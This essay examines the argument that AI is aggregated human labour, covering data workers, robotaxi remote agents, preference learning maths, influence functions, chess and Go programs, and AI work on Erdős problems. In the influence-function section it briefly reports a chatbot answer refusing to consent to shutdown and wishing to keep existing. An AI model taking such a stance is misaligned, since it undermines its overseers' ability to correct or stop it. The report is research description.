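In January 1956, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted to try out the Logic Theorist, their program for proving theorems, but their computer had not arrived. According to Simon's account, which Shalizi quotes, they wrote the parts of the program on index cards and gave them to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person carried out one subroutine or held one part of the memory, and together they proved the theorems. Simon's children, the oldest of whom was thirteen, did the computer's work without having to know any logic.

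The people who help train current systems are in the reverse position, since they supply judgement and leave the execution to the computer. They mark the pedestrians in a photograph, for example, or compare a chatbot's answers. Farrell and colleagues estimate that tens of thousands of people rate models' outputs. Organising such work is a sizeable business. In 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, one of the largest companies that do it, although the price doesn't reflect the value of labelling alone, because Scale's chief executive went to work for Meta as part of the deal.

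Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri gave this kind of labour a name in their 2019 book *Ghost Work*. Much of what they described was piecework that people found through online platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of it did not involve training a model. In one of their examples, Uber's software fails to match a driver's new photograph with the one on file because he has shaved off his beard, and a worker in India compares the two while he waits. Her judgement settles only that case, whereas a rater's choice slightly changes the model's later answers to people the rater will never meet, and this effect lasts after the rater has left.

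Robotaxis are a clear current example of people helping a system while it operates. When a car from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, meets something unusual, its software can contact a remote agent, who looks at live video from the car's cameras and may suggest, for example, which lane to take. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports Waymo's position that these agents give advice but do not steer or drive. Only a US team that handles crashes and other safety incidents can move a car, and only after the car has stopped. The other agents work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

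According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, or one for about every 43 cars in a fleet of 3,000 that gave more than 400,000 rides a week. Together, the agents worked about 11,760 hours a week, which is less than two minutes per ride, including any time spent waiting for requests. If Waymo's figures are right, its agents cannot be secretly driving the cars.

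The figures don't show how often a car needs help. In February 2026, US senator Ed Markey complained in a letter that companies had provided little information about this (Senator Markey's office, 2026). He sent 14 questions to seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, and asked, among other things, how often humans intervene. All seven replied, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), but Hawkins (2026) reported in *Robotaxi companies won't say how often remote operators intervene* that they still would not give that number. He added that only Tesla said it lets remote operators control the car. Even if the number were low, the agents would still matter, because a car that needs advice once in a hundred rides, and blocks a junction without it, depends on somebody being there to give it.

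People working on Amazon's checkout-free shops both labelled data to train the software and reviewed sales, but how much of each they did is disputed. Cameras and shelf sensors recorded what customers took, and customers paid automatically when they left. The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2024 that about 700 of every 1,000 sales had needed human review in 2022, and that more than 1,000 people in India worked on the system. On that account, the shops could not have worked without people reviewing most sales. Amazon disputed this, saying that the workers mostly labelled shopping data to improve the software and checked only a small minority of purchases.

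The shopping app Nate is a different case because prosecutors say its founder lied. Albert Saniger started the company around 2018 and told investors that its AI could complete a purchase on any shopping website after a single tap, apart from a few unusual cases. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, a 2025 press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand. According to the release, the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent", and Saniger restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it, telling employees that the figures were a trade secret. He allegedly raised more than $40 million. These are accusations, and the law presumes Saniger innocent.

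Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud for 'AI'* cites an earlier press report that gave a less extreme figure. Its sources said that people handled between 60% and 100% of Nate's transactions during 2021. The two accounts may be compatible. Prosecutors say that Nate's engineers built simple bots in late 2021 to handle some purchases, but the prosecutors don't count these bots as the AI that Saniger had advertised. Presto, which sold an AI system for taking drive-through orders, also relied on outsourced workers for 70% of them, according to a 2023 Bloomberg report cited in Inquirer POP!'s *Former CEO charged with fraud for faking AI*.

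If the allegations are true, Nate would have stopped completing purchases as soon as its workers stopped work. Without the people who support them, Waymo's cars would keep driving, though some would get stuck, and a language model would keep answering questions but gradually become out of date. The claim that AI is people's work presented as a machine's is therefore literally true of Nate as the prosecutors describe it, partly true of a robotaxi, and true of a language model only in the sense that its abilities came from people.

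Nate is therefore poor evidence for the aggregation argument. The charge against Saniger makes sense only if software that completes a purchase really differs from a call-centre worker who completes one, and he could hardly defend himself by saying that all AI is people's work.

### People also learn from other people

Nearly everything a person knows also came from somebody else. A doctor learned anatomy from textbooks, and her teachers corrected her mistakes much as raters correct a model's. She has probably never discovered a disease. Her diagnosis is still her own, and she is nobody's tool, so learning from others does not by itself make a system a tool.

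Jordan, who defends the aggregation argument, stresses that human intelligence is itself partly social. Lanier, who also defends it, writes in the New Yorker essay that his view flatters the technology, because civilisation is social collaboration too. These remarks make their description of AI more attractive, but they also weaken any argument that AI is only a tool because it is made of people's contributions.

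Farrell and colleagues answer that people do more than pass on what they have received. People perceive a changing world and act on it, build new models of it, revise those models when the evidence goes against them, and come up with new goals. Culture spreads the results, but without these abilities there would be nothing worth spreading. A doctor, for example, can notice that a treatment isn't working and stop believing what she read about it in her textbook. Farrell and colleagues say that a large model has no conception of truth and falsity and only generates text that resembles what people have written.

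Shalizi makes a similar point in terms borrowed from the historian Jacques Barzun. Intelligence belongs to an individual and dies with that person. Intellect is intelligence that people have stored in a form others can use. The alphabet is an example, because millions of people who could never have invented it have learned it. Shalizi thinks large models offer access to stored intellect but don't supply intelligence.

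Farrell and Shalizi quote research by Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein on decisions that officials make when dealing with the public. An official who meets a case that the rules did not foresee can use it to refine her understanding of the policy, whereas an algorithm sorts it using the boundary it has already learned, perhaps with great confidence.

This is a good answer, but it shifts the argument from where a system's knowledge came from to whether the system can check what it has learned against the world and form new aims. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle do both, though they wrote in early 2025 that existing systems were very far from it. That claim is about particular machines, so new ones could make it false even if they relied just as much on people's work.

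The claim that AI is people's work presented as a machine's is already too strong when an AI system checks its own work. A coding agent writes a change to a program, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries something else. Earlier human writing can't settle whether the program crashes, and the agent's next attempt responds to what actually happened. People also find out this way that a plausible idea is wrong, though the agent's testing is narrow and it may learn nothing lasting, because its parameters stay the same.

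Shalizi would object that telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. He adds that language models don't have goals even in the way a thermostat does. This is reasonable for a model that only continues text. But all a thermostat does is keep correcting its distance from a target, and a model in a coding agent's loop is part of a system that does the same until the tests pass.

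It is harder to say whether any such system forms new aims. The user of a coding agent supplies the task, and people usually wrote the tests. But people also get most of their aims from parents, employers and friends, and a nurse who follows a doctor's plan all week has not become a tool. She could come to think that the plan was harming the patient, and refuse to carry it out because she cares more about the patient than the plan. To show that the coding agent is only a tool, one would have to show that it cannot question or revise its aim as she can, and not just that somebody else supplied the aim.

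## How does a learning system combine many people's judgements?

The aggregation argument treats AI as people's combined judgement, but methods of combining judgements differ greatly. An official who counts ballots adds nothing to them, whereas an astronomer who fits an orbit to a hundred observers' sightings of a comet can predict where the comet will be on a night when nobody looks. The method that first ranked Google's search results is close to counting ballots, while a neural network is more like the fitted orbit, so "aggregate" describes some systems much better than others.

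### Links

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, published PageRank in 1998. It ranks web pages using the links that people put on their own pages for their own reasons, treating each link as a vote for the page it leads to. Each page's score is divided equally among the pages it links to, so a vote from a high-scoring page counts for more than one from an obscure page with the same number of links.

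Suppose the web had only three pages. A links to B and C, B links only to C, and C links only to A. B then receives half of A's score, C receives the other half plus all of B's, and A receives all of C's. The only scores that fit these conditions and add up to 1 are 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. A and B have one incoming link each, but A scores twice as much because C links to no other page.

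This looks circular, since the votes determine the scores and the scores determine the weight of the votes. In practice, a computer starts with equal scores and recalculates them until they stop changing. The full formula also gives every page a small fixed amount:

score(*p*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ score(*q*)/links(*q*)

The sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*, links(*q*) is the number of links on *q*, *N* is the number of pages, and *d* is usually 0.85. With this addition, the three scores become about 0.39, 0.21 and 0.40.

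PageRank aggregates the judgements people make when they link to web pages. Without the links, every page would have the same score, and people who want a better score can create pages that link to their own. The engineers supplied one judgement when they decided to count a link as approval, even though people also link to pages they are complaining about.

### Labels

When several annotators label the same photograph, the simplest way to combine their answers is to take the majority. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 why this helps. Suppose eleven annotators have to say whether a photograph shows a wolf or a dog. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least six of them are. The probability that exactly *k* are right is the number of ways to choose *k* people from eleven, times 0.7<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.3<sup>11−*k*</sup>.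 For *k* from 6 to 11, this gives

0.132 + 0.220 + 0.257 + 0.200 + 0.093 + 0.020 = 0.922

The majority is right about 92% of the time, although no individual annotator is right more than 70% of the time. With three annotators, the majority would be right 78% of the time, and with about a hundred it would almost never be wrong.

All of this depends on the annotators making their mistakes independently. If all eleven make the same mistakes, perhaps because they follow the same bad instructions, their majority is right 70% of the time, no more often than one annotator alone. Real cases usually fall in between. Suppose one photograph in five misleads everybody, such as one of a husky in deep snow, and each annotator gets 87.5% of the others right. Each is still right 70% of the time, but the majority can never do better than 80%, however many annotators there are. Voting makes things worse on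 questions that most people get wrong. If each of eleven independent annotators is right only 40% of the time, their majority is right about 25% of the time.

Engineers can also skip the vote and train a network on all the labels. Say seven of the eleven annotators chose "wolf" and four chose "dog". With the −log *p* penalty used in training language models, the total penalty for this photograph is smallest when the network gives "wolf" a probability of 7/11, or about 64%. Training therefore pushes the network towards the annotators' split. But the network uses the same parameters for every photograph, so the labels on one also affect its answers about similar photographs, including those no annotator saw.

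### Text

The phrase-matching translation programs that Lanier describes relied on tables of counts. Here is an invented fragment of such a table, for a program with 100 human translations of each of two French phrases.

| French phrase | English phrase | Times translators chose it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| prendre une décision | make a decision | 80 | 0.80 |
| prendre une décision | take a decision | 15 | 0.15 |
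| prendre une décision | reach a decision | 5 | 0.05 |
| prendre un café | have a coffee | 70 | 0.70 |
| prendre un café | get a coffee | 20 | 0.20 |
| prendre un café | take a coffee | 10 | 0.10 |

*Prendre* by itself usually means "take", so a program that translated word by word would print "take a coffee". This program prints "have a coffee" because most translators wrote that. The table counts the translators' choices, and with good enough records somebody could trace each choice to the translator who made it.

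Now suppose the program has to translate *prendre un thé*, a phrase that no translator in its collection has translated. It has to translate the shorter pieces *prendre* and *un thé* separately, and may well print "take a tea". Real systems also counted how common each English phrase was, which corrected some of these mistakes.

A neural network has no such table. It represents each word as a long list of numbers and combines these lists, layer by layer, into a probability for every possible next English word. Training adjusts both the lists and the way the network combines them. Because *thé* and *café* occur in similar sentences, they end up with similar lists, and what the network has learned about *prendre* before *café* carries over to *thé*. It can then produce "have a tea" even if none of the translators it learned from wrote that.

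If a program can set a separate probability for every phrase, the shares in the table are the probabilities that minimise the −log *p* penalty. A network reduces the same penalty using parameters that all phrases share, which lets it handle new phrases.

Google switched much of its translation service to neural networks in November 2016. *The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016), a New York Times Magazine article, reports that the improvement roughly equalled the old system's total gains over its lifetime. Jun Rekimoto, a professor at the University of Tokyo, tried the new system on his own Japanese version of the opening of Hemingway's "The Snows of Kilimanjaro", which mentions a leopard's frozen carcass near the summit. The old system's English ended with "there is no that nobody explained". The new one produced "No one has ever explained what leopard wanted at that altitude." Rekimoto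 had just written the Japanese, so the network could not have looked up an existing translation of it. The test still isn't clean, because Hemingway's English is famous and may have been in the training data.

It is hard to say whose judgement the network is aggregating when it translates *prendre un thé*. A defender of the aggregation argument could answer that it estimates what most translators would write, which is a fair description of what training rewards. But estimating what translators would write is different from counting what they wrote, and the estimate can be wrong about all of them. If the network treated medicines like drinks, it would translate *prendre un médicament* as "have a medicine". No translator made that mistake, so it can't be part of their combined judgement. The mistake would come from the function that the network learned, as do its correct translations of phrases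 that nobody translated.

### Preferences

Raters who compare a chatbot's answers supply choices instead of text. To turn the choices into scores, engineers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a number *u* and assumes that a rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b* with probability

P(*a* over *b*) = e<sup>*u*(*a*)</sup> / (e<sup>*u*(*a*)</sup> + e<sup>*u*(*b*)</sup>)

An answer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, an answer ahead by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one ahead by 2 wins 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

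The formula treats disagreement as noise around a single scale of quality. But raters may disagree because they want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the scoring model doesn't receive, such as who the rater is. It proves that when there is hidden context, the learned scores rank the answers in the same order as the Borda count, given unlimited data and evenly spread comparisons. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating the others.

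Suppose 60% of raters rank A over B over C, and the other 40% rank B over C over A. The table gives the share of raters who prefer the answer in each row to the answer in each column.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A wins a majority vote against either rival, but B has the highest average, so standard preference learning gives B the highest score and pushes the chatbot towards B. If raters compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. Because a single number for each answer can't represent two groups with different rankings, these scores imply that A beats B only 42% of the time, when 60% of raters prefer A.

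*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of the Borda rule, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other option head to head. Choosing B may still be reasonable, because 40% of the raters rank A last and nobody ranks B last.

The effect of C is harder to defend. If the engineers had left C out, A would have beaten B by 60% to 40%, even though nobody's opinion of A or B would have changed. So the result depends partly on which answers the engineers chose to show, and not only on the raters' judgements.

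The rule also rewards lying, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60% who like A best claim to rank C above B, B's average falls to 40% and C's rises to 50%, while A stays at 60% and wins.

A comparison also doesn't show how much a rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Users can say whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users are well off and each lose 1 unit of benefit from the extra reading, while the other 20% each gain 10. Mentioning the grant gives users an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but 80% of them vote against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank options correctly by average benefit.

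*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites Dai and Fleisig on two limits of the comparison with voting. An election has separate candidates, whereas a chatbot's possible answers form a vast, structured space, and the chatbot changes while people are still rating it. Raters have never seen most of the answers that the scoring model evaluates, so, as with *prendre un thé*, the scoring model has to extend their judgements to new cases.

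### Tracing an answer back to people

It is easy to find out who contributed to a tally, but harder to measure how much a document contributed to a neural network's answer. The direct way is to train the model again without that document, but doing this for millions of documents would take too much computation.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. The calculation starts with the direction in which a small change to the parameters would make the answer more probable. It then finds, for each document, the direction in which training on that document pushes the parameters. It corrects this push for the rest of the training data, because changes that would spoil many other predictions meet more resistance. A document has a high influence if its corrected push makes the answer more probable. In symbols, the influence of document *z* is

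−∇*f*(θ)<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, *f* is the logarithm of the answer's probability, *L* is the training penalty on the document, and ∇ marks the direction of steepest increase. The correction uses the matrix *H*, which describes how sharply the average penalty curves in each direction. An influence of 1 means adding one more copy of the document would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7.

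*H* has a row and a column for every parameter, so it is far too big to compute exactly for a large model. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) found an approximation that works for models with up to 52 billion parameters. They then scanned millions of short passages from the training text to see which had influenced particular answers.

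In a model with 22 billion parameters, the most influential 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the question. But 1% of several million passages is tens of thousands, and an extra copy of one passage would rarely make the answer more than about 10% more probable. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the answers came from the "collective contributions of many training examples". That weakens Farrell and Shalizi's claim about tracing answers to individual authors, because a typical answer has too many sources for any one person to count as its author.

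The connection between an answer and the passages that influenced it also changed with the size of the model. In one answer that Grosse and colleagues studied, a chatbot refused to consent to being shut down and said it would like to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer, and one was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a scene in which the spaceship computer Hal asks why its crew has to leave, and another about a man close to death in a desert. These passages share almost no wording with the chatbot's answer, but they are about the same thing.

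In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) examined whether models draw on specific answers or on general procedures. They gave 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, then ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each response. For the factual questions, the answer was in one of the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even though the 5 million documents contained many of the intermediate results.

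For the mathematical questions, the influential documents often described a method. For a question about the slope of a line between two points, they included JavaScript code that calculates slopes and a multiple-choice exercise on the formula. The same documents also tended to influence other slope questions with different numbers. A model could answer these questions without anyone having written down the slope of the particular line, whereas it could state the year Yale's Beinecke Library opened only because someone had written it down. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, a 2025 paper on a later stage of training, found that difficult maths examples and easy programming examples improved reasoning in both subjects, which also suggests that models learn methods they can use elsewhere.

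Ruis and colleagues could search only a sample of the training text, so documents with the exact answers might have been outside it. They consider this unlikely, because a model hardly needs rare documents to subtract small numbers. Unexpectedly, although individual documents mattered less for mathematics than for facts, in the larger model the top documents had a slightly bigger share of the total influence on mathematics, which may just be noise.

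Influence can be much more concentrated when the topic is narrow and documents are few. *Small edits, large models* (2026) traced the effects of 236 training documents, including Wikipedia edits promoting concern for animals. In each of five training runs, the ten most influential documents on questions about animal welfare were all such edits. On general questions about the same subjects, the edits ranked no better than chance. A few contributors could therefore shape what a model says on a subject that few others write about.

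All these findings depend on methods that may not measure what they are meant to. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings, partly because a change in a model's parameters needn't produce a matching change in its behaviour. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested them by retraining small models without selected sentences. For a fact such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the researchers removed every sentence that named both places and, for less common names, also those that named only one. Accuracy on the facts that the training text had supported fell by only three or four percentage points. Removing Warsaw even improved answers to some other questions, such as the capital of the Czech Republic, for which Warsaw had been a rival answer to Prague.

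Sindlinger and colleagues looked at the ten most influential sentences for each fact in a model trained on Wikipedia. Only 19% of these sentences named both things the fact connects, while 66% named just one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The methods for finding influential sentences did better with grammar. For sentences like "The boy hurt himself", many of the top results that lacked the exact pattern contained something related, such as "the boy hurt his knee". On average, the influential sentences were relevant, but they often didn't contain what the model had supposedly learned from them.

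An alternative is to search the training text for the same words as the model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this across trillions of tokens. The search finds text that the model may have copied, but a match doesn't show that the answer depended on that text. The search also fails easily when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that after the variables in a piece of code were renamed, OLMoTrace could trace only short excerpts to their source.

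Paying people for their contributions, as Lanier proposes, would require more reliable tools than influence functions, which Sindlinger and colleagues warn may pick out the wrong data and lead to unfair compensation. For example, someone who wrote only "Buenos Aires, October 23." might be paid for teaching a model the capital of Argentina.

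## Can a system go beyond the people it learned from?

The aggregation argument can mean three things. The weakest version is that human work goes into every AI system. A much stronger version is that this work limits a system to recombining what people already know. A third version is that people still decide which problems a system works on and what counts as solving them. Results from board games and mathematics refute the strong version, although the evidence for some of the most publicised discoveries of 2026 is poor.

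### Better than every player it copied

An imitator can be better than everyone it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on the written moves of games people played on the chess website Lichess. The models learned only to predict how the record of a game would continue. They weren't given the rules, a view of the board, or any reward for winning.

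The researchers trained three models, each only on games by players with ratings up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. These differences are large, since a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95% against them. After 300 games each against the chess program Stockfish, the 1000 and 1300 models both had ratings of around 1500. The 1500 model did not surpass the players it had learned from.

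The improvement appeared only when the researchers made the models' choices less random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly a language model favours the most likely continuation. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At temperature 1, the probabilities don't change.

Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, and the other 60% split evenly among six different mistakes. A model that has learned these shares plays the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1 and 73% of the time at temperature 0.5. At 0.001, the temperature at which Zhang and colleagues' models reached a rating of 1500, it practically always plays the best move, because each mistake has only a 10% share. But if the 60% had all made the same mistake, the model would practically always make that mistake at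 0.001.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under simplified conditions, a model at temperature 1 can't beat its best source. If it imitates *k* players perfectly, it gives each move the average of their probabilities, so its expected result *R* is the average of theirs:

*R*(model) = (1/*k*) × Σ *R*(player *i*) ≤ *R*(best player)

The measurements fit the idea that low temperature removes individual blunders. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average, but the gain was concentrated in a few positions, where it exceeded five points.

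The 1500 model probably failed because the moves of the players it learned from varied less, at least in the positions common enough to compare. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes don't explain the difference between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. If 1500-rated players mostly make the same errors, a vote among them can't correct those errors.

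All this supports the aggregation argument. The model beats each of its sources for the same reason that a majority of independent annotators beats one annotator. Zhang and colleagues write that the effect is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. The model's "vote" is partly a metaphor, though, because nearly every game is unique after about move 15. Usually no player in the collection had faced the same position, so the model had to extend what it had learned from other positions.

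### Learning from the game itself

The version of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had first learned to predict the moves of strong human players. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human examples and started with only the rules and random play.

For each position, AlphaGo Zero's network estimated which moves were promising and who would win. A search used these estimates to look ahead, which usually led to a better move than the network's first choice. The program played against itself using this search, and training then moved the network's estimates closer to the moves the search had selected and the results of the games. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle continued through millions of games.

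After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games, which predicted professional players' moves better but played worse. AlphaZero then extended the method to chess and shogi, and Zhang and colleagues say it far surpassed earlier champion chess programs such as Stockfish.

In board games, then, a system isn't limited by what people know about how to play. No one's opinion about good moves went into AlphaGo Zero, so its play can't be a combination of such opinions, even though people invented Go, wrote its rules into the program and defined what counts as winning. A defender of the aggregation argument could reasonably object that Go is unusual, because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and determine for certain who won. Nothing comparable exists for a translation or a medical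 diagnosis.

### Does checking answers add new abilities?

Mathematics and programming come closer to Go, because a computer can often check an answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes a solution, and a checker scores it 1 if the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. This training was the main advance behind "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

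One common training procedure has the model answer the same problem many times, then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more probable. If every answer fails, the scores are all the same and the model learns nothing from that problem. So the training has to start from problems the model already solves occasionally, which suggests that it may only make a model more reliable at what it could already do.

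In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing trained models with their base models (the same models before this training). They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@*k* for a large *k* measures how many problems it can solve at all.

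The two measures can give opposite rankings. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. After training, it has a 90% chance of solving each of seven problems and no chance of solving the other three. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 63%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve all ten, while the trained model would solve only seven.

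Yue and colleagues found this pattern throughout their tests in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better when *k* was small, and the base models overtook them as *k* grew. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at *k* = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning for 25 elementary problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them.

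They also found that the base models were already reasonably likely to produce the trained models' solutions. They concluded that current training of this kind makes a model more likely to use good reasoning it already has, and less likely to try other approaches that sometimes work. Models did acquire new reasoning patterns from a stronger model when they were trained on its solutions, a method called distillation.

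Nvidia researchers reached a different conclusion a month later, in a paper on prolonged reinforcement learning, or ProRL. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a broad mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some of the puzzles that its starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were greatest where the starting model had been weak. On some mathematics tests where the starting model was already good, the training added little or even reduced the range of problems it could solve, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

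*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that this kind of training can take a model beyond its base. A curriculum is a planned order of problems, usually from easier to harder. This would plausibly help, since a model that never solves a hard problem might start to solve it occasionally after practising on easier ones.

The two sides may therefore both be right about the training they studied. Their dispute also depends on what counts as an ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even a program that picked words at random would eventually write a correct proof if it had enough attempts. They answer that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. But a correct answer among 1,024 attempts is no use to somebody who can't recognise it, so the reliability that training adds matters a great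 deal.

The limit that Yue and colleagues found is the base model. Even if they are right, people's knowledge may not limit these models, because a base model can write arguments that no person has written, just as a translation network can translate phrases that no translator has seen.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want to extend learning by trial well beyond games. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that the best human data is running out and that imitation can't produce insights people don't yet have. For example, a system trained on the beliefs of three centuries ago might have explained the physical world with Newton's mechanics, but would have needed experiments to get further.

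Silver and Sutton expect future systems to learn over months or years from a continuous stream of experience instead of short, separate conversations. These systems would act through sensors and software as well as text, and plan by predicting how their actions would affect the world. Their rewards would come from measured results. Human raters usually judge an answer before anyone has tried it, so a system trained on their ratings can't learn a better strategy that they fail to appreciate. If a chatbot instead learned from people who baked its cake recipes and reported how the cakes tasted, its recipes could become better than any the raters would have picked.

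People would still set the goals for such a system, but they would no longer need to know how to reach them. In Silver and Sutton's example, a user asks for help getting fitter, and the system turns this into a reward based on measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's later feedback can change how much each measurement counts.

Silver and Sutton's best existing example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. It started from about 100,000 human-written proofs, then generated about 100 million more by trial and error. Lean makes mathematics a good place to look for new knowledge, because a proof can pass the check even if no person knew the answer beforehand.

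### Open problems in mathematics

An early claim of this kind was wrong. In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed, which is useful but is what we would expect from the aggregation argument.

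Bloom later helped design a much better test. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose them for their difficulty and interest from the 652 unsolved problems on his site, and included only those whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a leading journal. The AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean without human help. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, gave each of five models one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

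OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 problems, and the other four models settled none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra settled three more. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the computing cost of these five solutions, including all failed attempts, at more than $220,000. Publishing the failures matters because AI companies usually announce successes without reporting how many problems they tried.

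One of the two conjectures that Astra settled within the budget is about networks of points and links. A network is two-colourable if every point can be coloured red or blue so that no link joins two points of the same colour. The conjecture concerns infinite networks in which any piece with *n* points can be made two-colourable by deleting at most *f*(*n*) links. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that, however slowly *f* grows, some network of this kind needs infinitely many colours. Astra proved that if *f* grows slowly enough, three colours always suffice.

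The oldest of the five is a question Erdős first asked in 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. The best earlier construction brought the largest number down to about 22% of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Astra proved that with enough numbers it can fall below any fixed fraction, so the conjecture is false.

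In both cases the answer was the opposite of what Erdős had expected, so a system that merely reported the prevailing expert opinion would have got both wrong. Lean verification also rules out the possibility that the model fooled its readers with something plausible but wrong.

A defender of the aggregation argument can still say that people supplied the methods. Epoch AI gave the models an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, and Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often rearrange existing ideas. They consider it too early to say how new Astra's ideas are. But an AI solution can give mathematicians something to build on. Quanta Magazine describes one that drew on a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems.

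By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these came from OpenAI's release on 6 October of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Most of the results followed one fixed procedure, which on average used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

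OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Reports differ on who found the errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals.

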